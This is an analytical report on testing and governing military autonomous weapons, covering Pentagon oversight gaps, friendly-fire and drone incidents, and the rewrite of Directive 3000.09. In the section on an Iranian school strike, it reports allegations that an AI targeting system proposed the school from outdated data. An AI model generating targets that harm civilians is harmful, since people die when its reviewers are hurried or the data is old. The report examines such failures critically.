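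Software updates limit how large a test record can grow. At 20 trials a day, a month allows 600 trials, enough to exclude rates above 0.5%. If Blue changes the software every month and treats each version as new, its record never excludes a rate of 1 in 250 (0.4%). Engineers can carry over some evidence when they know which part they changed. That is harder after they retrain a neural network, because retraining can alter its behaviour on images unrelated to the fault they wanted to fix.

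AI performance can also decline after deployment. HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions* quotes a GAO warning that armed forces must monitor deployed AI continuously in case new data make it worse. A later GAO report on federal AI purchases again listed the concern that a model's performance may degrade over time.

### What the auditors found

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 AI uses that the department had reported by February, and officials thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The auditors looked closely at ten uses, one from each of ten services and agencies. The ten included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI,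 software that carries out tasks with some independence.

Six of the ten officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, KJZZ reported. Finding risks is part of a tester's job, so the four who had identified none are at least as worrying as the six, unless their projects were too new for anyone to have looked. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some projects were at an early stage. Four officials also said their project's requirements did not match the department's six principles, one of which covers testing and verification. Czyz pointed out that the principles come from a memo, which is not binding as a department instruction would be.

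The Air Force told the auditors that its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data and algorithms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the review. If testers can't see which images a supplier used to train a target recogniser, they can't be sure that their test images are new to it, and a high score may only mean that the software was trained on them.

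The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which should help with such problems, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that the division's job is to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. By that reasoning, the vacancies should slow adoption. Owen Daniels, a Georgetown University analyst, told Military Times that people can control a system only if development, testing and training have taught them where it stops working. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to write a charter for the council that coordinates this work and to address the staffing shortage.

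The review is good evidence about paperwork and posts but weak evidence about weapons, because GAO asked officials about their procedures and did not measure how often any system failed. The auditors cautioned that the ten cases don't represent all 378. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy required the department to speed up, so it can't show the effects of the extra speed.

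The Pentagon also has fewer people to check its operational tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the staff of the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The cut leaves fewer people outside the services who can judge whether a test was hard enough and report their findings to Congress. It does not directly reduce the number of days at sea, because the services run most operational tests themselves.

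Some drone boat tests went badly in 2025. Reuters reported in August that during a US Navy trial off California, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen uncrewed boats failed in a separate Navy test in May, and that sailors warned of a risk to life.

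None of these accidents and breakdowns involved a boat choosing the wrong target. The reports omit the number of uneventful runs, so they don't establish a failure rate. Trials are meant to find such faults, and a navy that never found any would probably not be testing hard enough. But boats that stall and collide are far from completing thousands of encounters without failure.

### Competitions and borrowed results

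Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command comes with a new way of choosing weapons, called Project Agincourt. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October 2026 that "evidence will decide outcomes," according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Competitions, exercises and performance in combat will determine which systems gain funding and which lose it. West and Strasiser promise not to declare anything ready on paper, and set no date for operational testing to begin.

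Tying money to performance is better than tying it to a contractor's presentation, but a competition only ranks the entrants, and the best of them may not be good enough. The winner's score is also likely to overstate its accuracy. If ten designs all hit 70% of the time and each fires 20 shots, the luckiest will hit about 17, or 85%, on average. Officials can correct for this by testing the winner again and ignoring the first score. Rare mistakes hardly affect the ranking, because in 20 runs a boat that attacks the wrong vessel once in 1,000 encounters will almost always look the same as one that does so once in 10,000. A company therefore gains nothing in the competition by spending money to prevent such mistakes, unless the organisers include harmless vessels and heavily penalise attacks on them.

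It also matters who runs the tests. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies West and Strasiser's office as the body to watch for development and developmental testing, and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. When one organisation both tests the boats and uses them, engineers can respond faster to sailors' complaints, but the people who would declare a failure are also under pressure to deploy. West and Strasiser have said that urgency "does not excuse imprecision", according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*. Precision is easier to check from outside, but Hegseth halved the outside office.

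Hegseth chose a different shortcut for defences against drones, telling officials in a memo of 28 September 2026 to reuse results that another service or agency had already obtained. According to the department's announcement, carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If testing suggests low or manageable risk, officials can approve a system temporarily while others finish the documents.

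The statistics partly support this. If five services each test the same system 60 times without a failure and keep the results to themselves, each can rule out only failure rates above about 5%. If they pool the results, all five can rule out rates above 1%.

Pooling works less well for mistaken engagements, because those depend on the surroundings as well as the system. Few harmless aircraft fly near a desert base, so a gun's perfect record there is weak evidence for how it would perform at a base beside an airport. An official would have to recognise the second base as a different use, and decide whether a software update counts as a material change. Often the official can't know whether an update is material without running the test that the memo discourages.

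Officials who review counter-drone requests have an incentive to approve them. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrected copy, dated 5 November, mainly changed which lawyers handle the legal reviews, so the rules on reusing test results appear to stand.

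The memo is less sweeping because it leaves the rules on operational use of these defences unchanged, and because many of the systems it covers are sensors or jammers that do not choose targets. It also contains a principle that applies well beyond drones. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, buying, testing or delivering a system counts as success only if operators have the people, permissions, policies and training to use it lawfully and safely. By that standard, passing their trials does not make Blue's boats ready, because the crews still lack guidance on what to do when the link fails.

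### Combat as the final test

No test range can reproduce an enemy who changes his jamming overnight because yesterday's attack worked. A weapon that keeps working for months against such an enemy has passed a test its makers could not have designed. Combat can also expose failures that demonstrations miss. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using Anduril's Altius drone in 2024 because it crashed and missed its targets. A long war also produces far more trials than any test programme could fund, which is the best reason to take combat seriously as validation.

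Other armed forces want to learn from Ukraine's combat experience. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that allies would be able to train AI models on his country's combat data, and Britain has an agreement with Ukraine on such data. The footage shows smoke, camouflage and damaged vehicles that staged footage would lack. But training a model on it does not validate the model. Engineers have to keep some of the footage back for testing, in whole flights or whole months, because two frames from the same flight look so alike that recognising one after seeing the other proves very little.

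The data also omit much of what a tester needs. Suppose a unit launches 400 drones and releases video of the 40 that hit something. Viewers see only hits, although the weapon worked one time in ten. This can happen without dishonesty, since a jammed drone may send back no video of its failure. Strikes on the wrong target are even harder to count. A video may show a vehicle exploding without showing whether it was a decoy or who was inside, and a unit that has hit the wrong people has a strong reason not to publish. A force that wants to use combat as validation would need to log every launch, including the failures, and have someone outside the unit investigate a random sample of strikes.

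Even a complete log would come from one war. The software would have learned what Russian vehicles look like in Ukrainian fields and how Russian units jam, but Red may have different boats and jammers. The difference in how many civilians are present is probably more important. Most people have fled the villages nearest the front, so a drone searching there comes across few harmless objects it could attack by mistake, while Blue's boats would be searching a strait full of ferries and fishing vessels.

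## Incidents in war and in armed standoffs

Friendly-fire deaths are better evidence than successful strikes because investigators can usually examine the weapon's settings and the orders given, and interview witnesses. The best-documented cases come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft within ten days. For these and later incidents, it helps to ask what the machine did, what people knew and decided, what procedure they lacked, and whether the conflict escalated.

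### A Tornado that looked like a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply and fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet.

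The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on models made all over the world, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land met them, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the Army should have based them on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Blue's boats would make the same kind of mistake if their profile of a Red patrol craft also fitted a trawler.

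An electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query could have saved the Tornado, but IFF failed on both the jet and the battery. The jet's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The crew launched the missile, and the Ministry of Defence's description of the battery as operating "autonomously" means that the unit was working apart from its headquarters.

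The crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) mentions in passing a decision time of under ten seconds. The British board had the jet's data recorder and the witness statements, so a minute is probably the better figure. A minute, unlike ten seconds, is long enough for an officer to ask another unit what it sees.

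US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command attributed the error to the IFF failure. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules themselves among the causes. Crews that Blue has trained to follow its doctrine could therefore still fire on friendly forces if the doctrine was written for a different enemy.

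### The F/A-18 and the second look

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put the Patriot launchers on standby so that they had a chance to look again before one fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless somebody stops it. On 2 April, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but for a battery in automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire. The first available launcher fired on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

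Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered two missiles launched. Central Command did not explain what had fooled the operators, and it disciplined nobody.

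The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the machine launched the missile while the officer thought he was only getting ready, which makes this a mistaken engagement by a weapon with a human on the loop. According to Central Command, people ordered the shot based on a false classification. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns, and his team read the inquiry documents. He had warned against automatic mode since the early 1990s, so the shootdowns supported what he already believed. His account still explains more, because it gives reasons for both the false track and the launch.

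The case also shows how hastily written doctrine can fail. Commanders had identified a real problem and ordered a sensible remedy within days. But the remedy changed the effect of the word "ready", and the officer who used it either didn't know that or forgot it under pressure. A memo to its boats' operators would not protect Blue from the same mistake.

The agreement between the two batteries is a warning for allies who share data. If each of three stations had a one in 100 chance of making the error and their errors were independent, all three would make it once in a million cases. If the same interference misled all of them, they would agree on the false target about once in 100. Green's frigate can give Blue a useful second opinion only if its own sensors are tracking the target. If it only displays Blue's track, its confirmation makes Blue more confident without providing any new information.

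### What the Patriot's success concealed

Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and judged the missile defence "a substantial success". US Patriot units also mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so there was one mistaken shootdown for about every 20,000 sorties, but the two made up 18% of the units' 11 engagements.

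Both figures are correct, but a navy that has just run a good trial could easily quote the wrong one. There were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile, so even a very low rate of mistaken fire on friendly aircraft accounted for a large share of the shots. A system tested mainly against targets would look excellent until it had to operate among that many friendly flights.

According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had already found that Patriot misclassified aircraft and missiles, but the finding did not reach operator training, tactics or standing procedures. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. Using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army confident, and by 2003 automatic operation had become normal. This is some of the best evidence that a successful performance can make a force less careful, as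 the theory of early overconfidence predicts.

This case is weaker evidence for delaying a weapon until its doctrine is ready, since the Army had had 19 years to prepare. A test report had identified the fault, but crews were not trained to deal with it. In a 2006 test of new software built to correct the problems of 2003, mistaken engagements like those in Iraq were still far too frequent, and crews had again arrived poorly trained.

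The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, but it accepted that defense against heavy missile attacks would need to be largely automatic. People can also misidentify targets on their own. In another incident that month in 2003, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it. In December 2024, an American cruiser shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea. A command investigation attributed the error to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025).

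The Patriot cases did not widen the war. The victims belonged to the same coalition as the battery, and Britain had no reason to suspect a deliberate attack. The cases are therefore strong evidence of how mistaken engagements happen, but they provide almost no evidence of how a rival would react to one.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six aircrew ejected and survived.

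That wording may misleadingly suggest that a ground battery fired on friendly aircraft, as in 2003. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one crewed Kuwaiti F/A-18. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single jet may have fired three missiles as Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. Central Command declined to comment during its investigation. In September, the Congressional Research Service still listed the three losses as friendly fire, according to Valduga (2026) in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*.

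Friendly fire is well established, but only unnamed sources have identified the shooter, and nothing reported so far suggests that automation chose the targets. The case therefore shouldn't count as evidence against autonomous weapons. If a pilot did fire, it is instead an example of a trained person misidentifying three allied aircraft in a crowded sky. Nobody yet knows whether the failure was in IFF, airspace control or the pilot's orders, so it isn't clear what the allies should change.

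### The Global Hawk and the cancelled strike

Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz on 20 June 2019. A crew on the ground was flying the drone, and Iranian officers made the decision to shoot. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump said he cancelled a retaliatory strike after learning that about 150 people would die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

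Trump also told reporters that it would have made a big difference if an American had been aboard. An Iranian commander said that his forces had chosen not to hit a crewed American patrol aircraft flying nearby with about 35 people on it. If he was telling the truth, both governments treated shooting down a drone as less serious than shooting down a crewed aircraft, though they had not agreed to do so. This is consistent with wargames in which players retaliated less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft.

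Later events also fit the idea that the absence of a crew made restraint easier in June. In December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. Within two days the United States bombed the militia it blamed, and within a week of the attack it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. But tension had grown in the meantime, a crowd had attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, and Trump may have had other reasons for holding back in June. Two responses by one president can't establish how much of the difference came from the absence of a crew.

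Trump suggested that a "loose and stupid" Iranian officer might have fired by mistake, even though the head of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had called the shot a clear message. Trump did not want a war, and he treated the attack as a possible accident. The more common fear is that a rival will mistake an accident for an attack. Red's leaders could also treat a shot from one of Blue's boats as a possible accident, if they wanted to and none of their people had been killed.

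### Drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, about 19 drones crossed into Poland, a NATO member. Many were cheap decoys without warheads. As far as is publicly known, they followed preset routes and did not select targets, so they were not autonomous weapons in the sense used here.

Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no strikes on targets in Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course. Polish leaders thought there were far too many drones for an accident, while Trump said it might have been a mistake. A drone on a preset route can drift when an enemy disrupts its satellite navigation, but an attacker testing NATO's defences can deliberately send one along the same path, so the wreckage could not show what Moscow had intended.

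Polish and Dutch fighters shot down three or four of the drones, and nobody died. Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which lets any member bring a threat before the allies, and within days NATO announced more air patrols along its eastern border. The allies could respond without deciding whether the drones had strayed, because shooting down intruders over their own territory and adding patrols made sense either way.

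They were less prepared for the cost and side effects of doing so. They sent some of the world's most expensive fighters after drones made partly of foam. Polish officials first blamed a drone for damage to a house in the village of Wyryki, but the Polish press later reported that a missile from a Polish jet had probably hit it.

Green's captain in the strait would find it harder to respond this way, because the boats there are armed, the water belongs to no one, and firing on a boat would look like joining the fight. The mild response over Poland also carries a risk, since a rival that faces no consequences for an ambiguous intrusion may try another.

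### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

Of the incidents covered here, the Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the one in which software had the most freedom to choose. People chose a petrol station 14 km from the front line, and software probably picked out its propane tanks. The drone flew in with about five others, none of which exchanged radio signals with an operator, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. It never reached the tanks. It failed to get round a nearby building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, and exploded close to people sheltering there. Three of them died, including a 19-year-old student.

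The deaths therefore came from a failure to steer on the way to the tanks, which the software may have chosen exactly as its designers intended. A pilot with a working link might have avoided the building, but would still have been attacking a petrol station in a city.

The Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators who judged the drone autonomous relied on two observations. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, which is good evidence that nobody was steering at the end. However, a drone without antennas can also fly to fixed coordinates, so their absence does not show that the software picked a target. Specialists found stronger evidence on an unencrypted Nvidia computer, which held images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the drone should attack.

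Reports differ on which drones the computers came from. Hindustan Times reports that investigators found them inside two of the drones used in the strike, while The Insider says they came from the wreckage of other Russian drones. If the code came from a similar drone, its use in this strike is a reasonable but less direct inference. Nvidia confirmed that it made the hardware, but this doesn't show what software the drones ran, because the same computer can run almost any program. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Her assessment is significant evidence, though an independent examination of the code would be stronger.

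The headline *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) goes somewhat beyond this evidence, because people had already chosen the petrol station. The Russian operators' rules about sending such a drone into a city are unknown. The strike did not visibly widen the war, in which the two countries had been attacking each other's cities for years.

### A school on a target list

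During the war with Iran in 2026, an American strike hit a school. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) summarises the allegations that the strike relied on out-of-date data, that an AI algorithm identified the target, and that the people responsible for checking it missed the error. The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a potential war crime, but this finding doesn't establish what the software contributed.

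Even if every allegation is true, the software would have been a decision-support system and people would have approved and carried out the strike, so this was not an autonomous engagement. The US military used such software widely in the war. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir and running Anthropic's Claude, helped to generate and rank targets. But its use in the campaign does not show that it proposed the school as a target.

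Outdated data can also lead to deadly mistakes when no AI is involved. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. US officials said that the CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and had relied on maps and databases that did not show the embassy's current address. The Chinese government did not accept that explanation, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, but the two countries did not fight.

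The Belgrade error passed through several human reviews of a short target list. Software that produces a much longer list could make such errors more common by copying an outdated record into many recommendations and leaving reviewers less time for each. It could also make them rarer if it were programmed to flag every record that nobody had checked for a year. To find out which happened in Iran, an investigator would need to know when the school's record was last updated, whether the system displayed that date, and how long the reviewer spent on the record. Automation bias is a plausible explanation for the missed error, but a hurried officer with a paper list might have missed it too.

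If the allegations are right, the procedure for approving the strike lacked a check on the age of the data. The strike killed people in a country already at war with the United States, so it can't show whether a similar error would start a war. It could still do political damage, since even a lawful strike, as Summers points out, can split a coalition or turn away a third party whose help is needed for a settlement.

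### Looking for a war that a machine widened

The incidents can be compared by how large a role software played in choosing the target and by whether the two sides were states that could still have gone to war over the incident.

| Incident | Who or what chose the target | Relations between shooter and victim | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Software classified it and the crew fired | Allies | Inquiries and new procedures |
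| F/A-18, 2003 | Software classified it; accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire | Same country | No disciplinary action |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Probably a pilot | Allies | An investigation |
| Global Hawk, 2019 | Iranian officers | Rivals in a standoff | A cancelled strike and cyberattacks |
| Poland, 2025 | People, if anyone chose a target there | Rivals in a standoff | Shootdowns, consultations and more patrols |
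| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | People chose the petrol station, software probably the aiming point | Already at war | The war continued |
| Iranian school, 2026 | Software allegedly proposed it and people approved | Already at war | A UN inquiry |

None of these incidents is a documented case of an autonomous engagement widening a war between states, and no established case is publicly known elsewhere. The closest earlier candidate is from Libya's civil war. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020, and described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that a drone had selected a victim by itself, and several foreign states were already involved in the war.

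This absence is weak evidence that such escalation is unlikely. In the incidents where software had the most influence, the victims were allies or an enemy already under attack. In the two standoffs between rivals, people made the choices or the drones flew preset routes. No incident in the table combines an autonomous shot with a rival not yet at war, as a confrontation in the strait would.

Even a few relevant cases would be weak evidence of how often mistaken engagements escalate. The earlier model of the strait assumed that 20% would escalate if the two sides had no agreed procedures. At that rate, there is about a 50% chance that none of three such incidents would escalate. By the 95% confidence standard used for tests, three incidents without escalation would rule out only escalation rates above 63%.

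Armed forces have operated automated air defences for decades, apparently without one starting a war, which is somewhat more reassuring. But Summers notes that these systems complete engagements on their own only within narrow conditions that people set in advance. Most also defend a ship or a base against something flying at it. An autonomous boat that searches a strait for vessels to attack would encounter many more kinds of object, and its mistakes would be harder to excuse as self-defence.

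Secrecy hides cases as well. Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary on the F/A-18, and the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot remains classified. Everyone involved soon knew about those errors. A state whose boat fired on a rival by mistake would have even more reason for secrecy, because the rival could learn from a full explanation how to cause the same error again. The state might instead blame an operator or claim that it had meant to fire. The Zaporizhzhia investigators could read the drone's code only because it was unencrypted, and developers could easily encrypt the code in later drones.

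The British board wrote that it could not have reconstructed the loss of the Tornado so accurately without the US Army's help. It had wreckage from one side of the encounter and witness statements from both. If Blue's boat sank a Red patrol craft, Red would have the wreck and Blue would have the boat's log, and neither would have much reason to share its evidence. The proposed incident hotlines would at least let them talk. Without some exchange of evidence, historians might conclude that a war was started on orders when it began with a software error.

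## The policy record: how far doctrine trails fielding

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 followed its rules, which the British inquiry listed among the causes. Armed forces can write or correct some rules faster than others, depending on the kind of document that contains them.

A policy directive is an instruction from a defence ministry to its own officials. It sets out what they must check before anyone develops, buys or fields a weapon, and who may approve it. Doctrine manuals and rules of engagement are for the forces that use the weapon.

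According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel each directive every ten years. Horowitz, then the official responsible for its policy on autonomous weapons, said this timetable had driven the policy's latest revision. The revision took at least several months, since FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that officials were already discussing changes in 2022. The two latest editions of the US joint targeting manual came out 19 months apart, in September 2024 and April 2026. Rules of engagement can change much faster. In 2003, commanders needed only days for a similar kind of order, putting the Patriot launchers on standby.

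### Why a new directive doesn't train a crew

Suppose Blue's defence ministry rewrites its directive on autonomous boats in three months. The navy then takes 19 months to revise its doctrine manual, and instructors take six months to write a course. One school trains five crews a month, so training all 60 of Blue's crews takes another year. The last crew finishes 40 months after the ministry began the rewrite. If the ministry had spent a year on the directive, that crew would have finished after 49 months, so the faster rewrite shortens the whole process by less than a fifth.

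These numbers are invented. Blue could overlap some of the steps, for instance by letting instructors work from a draft of the manual, and it could send the crews interim orders within days. But crews that have not practised a new order may misunderstand it, as happened when a Patriot officer told his batteries to bring their launchers to "ready".

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it aimed to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. The current public version took effect on 25 January 2023. *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* lists its main requirements: designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force, and the weapon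 must have performed reliably under realistic conditions. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, although in the earlier model of the strait, whether the boats made Blue safer depended on whether there was one mistake in 1,000 encounters or one in 10,000.

Senior Pentagon officials must approve most weapons that would choose their own targets before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, they must also confirm that operators have adequate training, procedures and doctrine for the system. On paper, then, Pentagon policy already forbids much of the fielding ahead of doctrine. But the review exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive ones, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers, which AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization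 Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

Outsiders can't check how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is also hard to police because, as Just Security notes, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of how forces choose to use them. If Blue's boats are among them, Blue may be able to field an autonomous weapon just by changing a setting.

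The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. That is reasonable, since a gun defending a ship from missiles needs different supervision from a boat searching a strait. But the vagueness also means that two officers could read the same directive and give opposite orders for what a boat should do when its communications are jammed.

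In June 2026 a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave a stricter account, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such requirement. If the official meant that a person approves each engagement, he or she was describing the Pentagon's practice or preference, which it could change without revising the directive.

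People also disagreed about the purpose of the 2023 revision. Horowitz called the changes relatively minor clarifications. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new version seemed designed to help bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal. Both could be right, because a clearer approval process makes approval easier to obtain, and Horowitz himself says the directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon.

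### From Replicator to an order for a rewrite

In August 2023, seven months after the revision, the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within 24 months. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that officials wanted to keep pace with China and that experts expected the programme to force hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough for weapons. According to press reports in 2025, hundreds of vehicles had been delivered when the deadline passed, though the programme's secrecy makes the total hard to check.

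The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator late in 2025. It started with a budget of $225 million, and for fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it, 240 times as much, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In the same request, the Pentagon proposed cutting the budget of its independent operational testing office by two-thirds.

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memo called for an "AI-first" force. He also adopted a policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March. If suppliers can't set such limits by contract, the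 government's own directive matters more.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of that directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed. The memorandum still requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Operators can do neither once a boat has lost its link, unless "corrective action" includes limits that the boat applies to itself.

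The deadlines were in an odd order, because officials had to finish the rules for approving weapons a month before they had to submit the methods for testing them. The rewritten directive was due on 3 September, and standard methods for testing AI and a curriculum for its users were due on 3 October. Annual reviews could also outpace training. In the invented example of Blue's crews, three reviews would pass before the last crew had trained on the first version.

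As of 4 December 2026, the Pentagon had not published a rewritten directive, and no one had publicly described its contents. The rewrite may be late, or officials may have finished it and kept it internal. Until the text is public, outsiders cannot tell whether it loosens the 2023 requirements, tightens them or only clarifies the terms.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the deadline within a week of the order. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that hasty changes could cause friendly fire and kill civilians in countries that host American forces. He added that an adversary might trigger such an incident to make the host restrict or withdraw American access to its bases. In the strait, Red might use a decoy to trick one of Blue's boats into firing on a Green trawler. If Green then closed its ports to Blue, Red would have gained more than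 it could by sinking the boat.

Gallego cited no case of an adversary doing this. In two of his six questions, he asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the possibility and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. He wanted answers by 26 June. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS interviewed Gallego the week after he sent the letter.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the rewrite because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That answers only part of Gallego's objection. Commanders have good reason to avoid a boat that misses its targets, but they may not learn that Red can fool it until Red has done so.

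### The targeting manual

The revised joint targeting manual, which sets out how US forces decide what to fire at, is better evidence of official thinking than the missing directive. The Pentagon approved it in April 2026 without announcing it. The manual is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new edition, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

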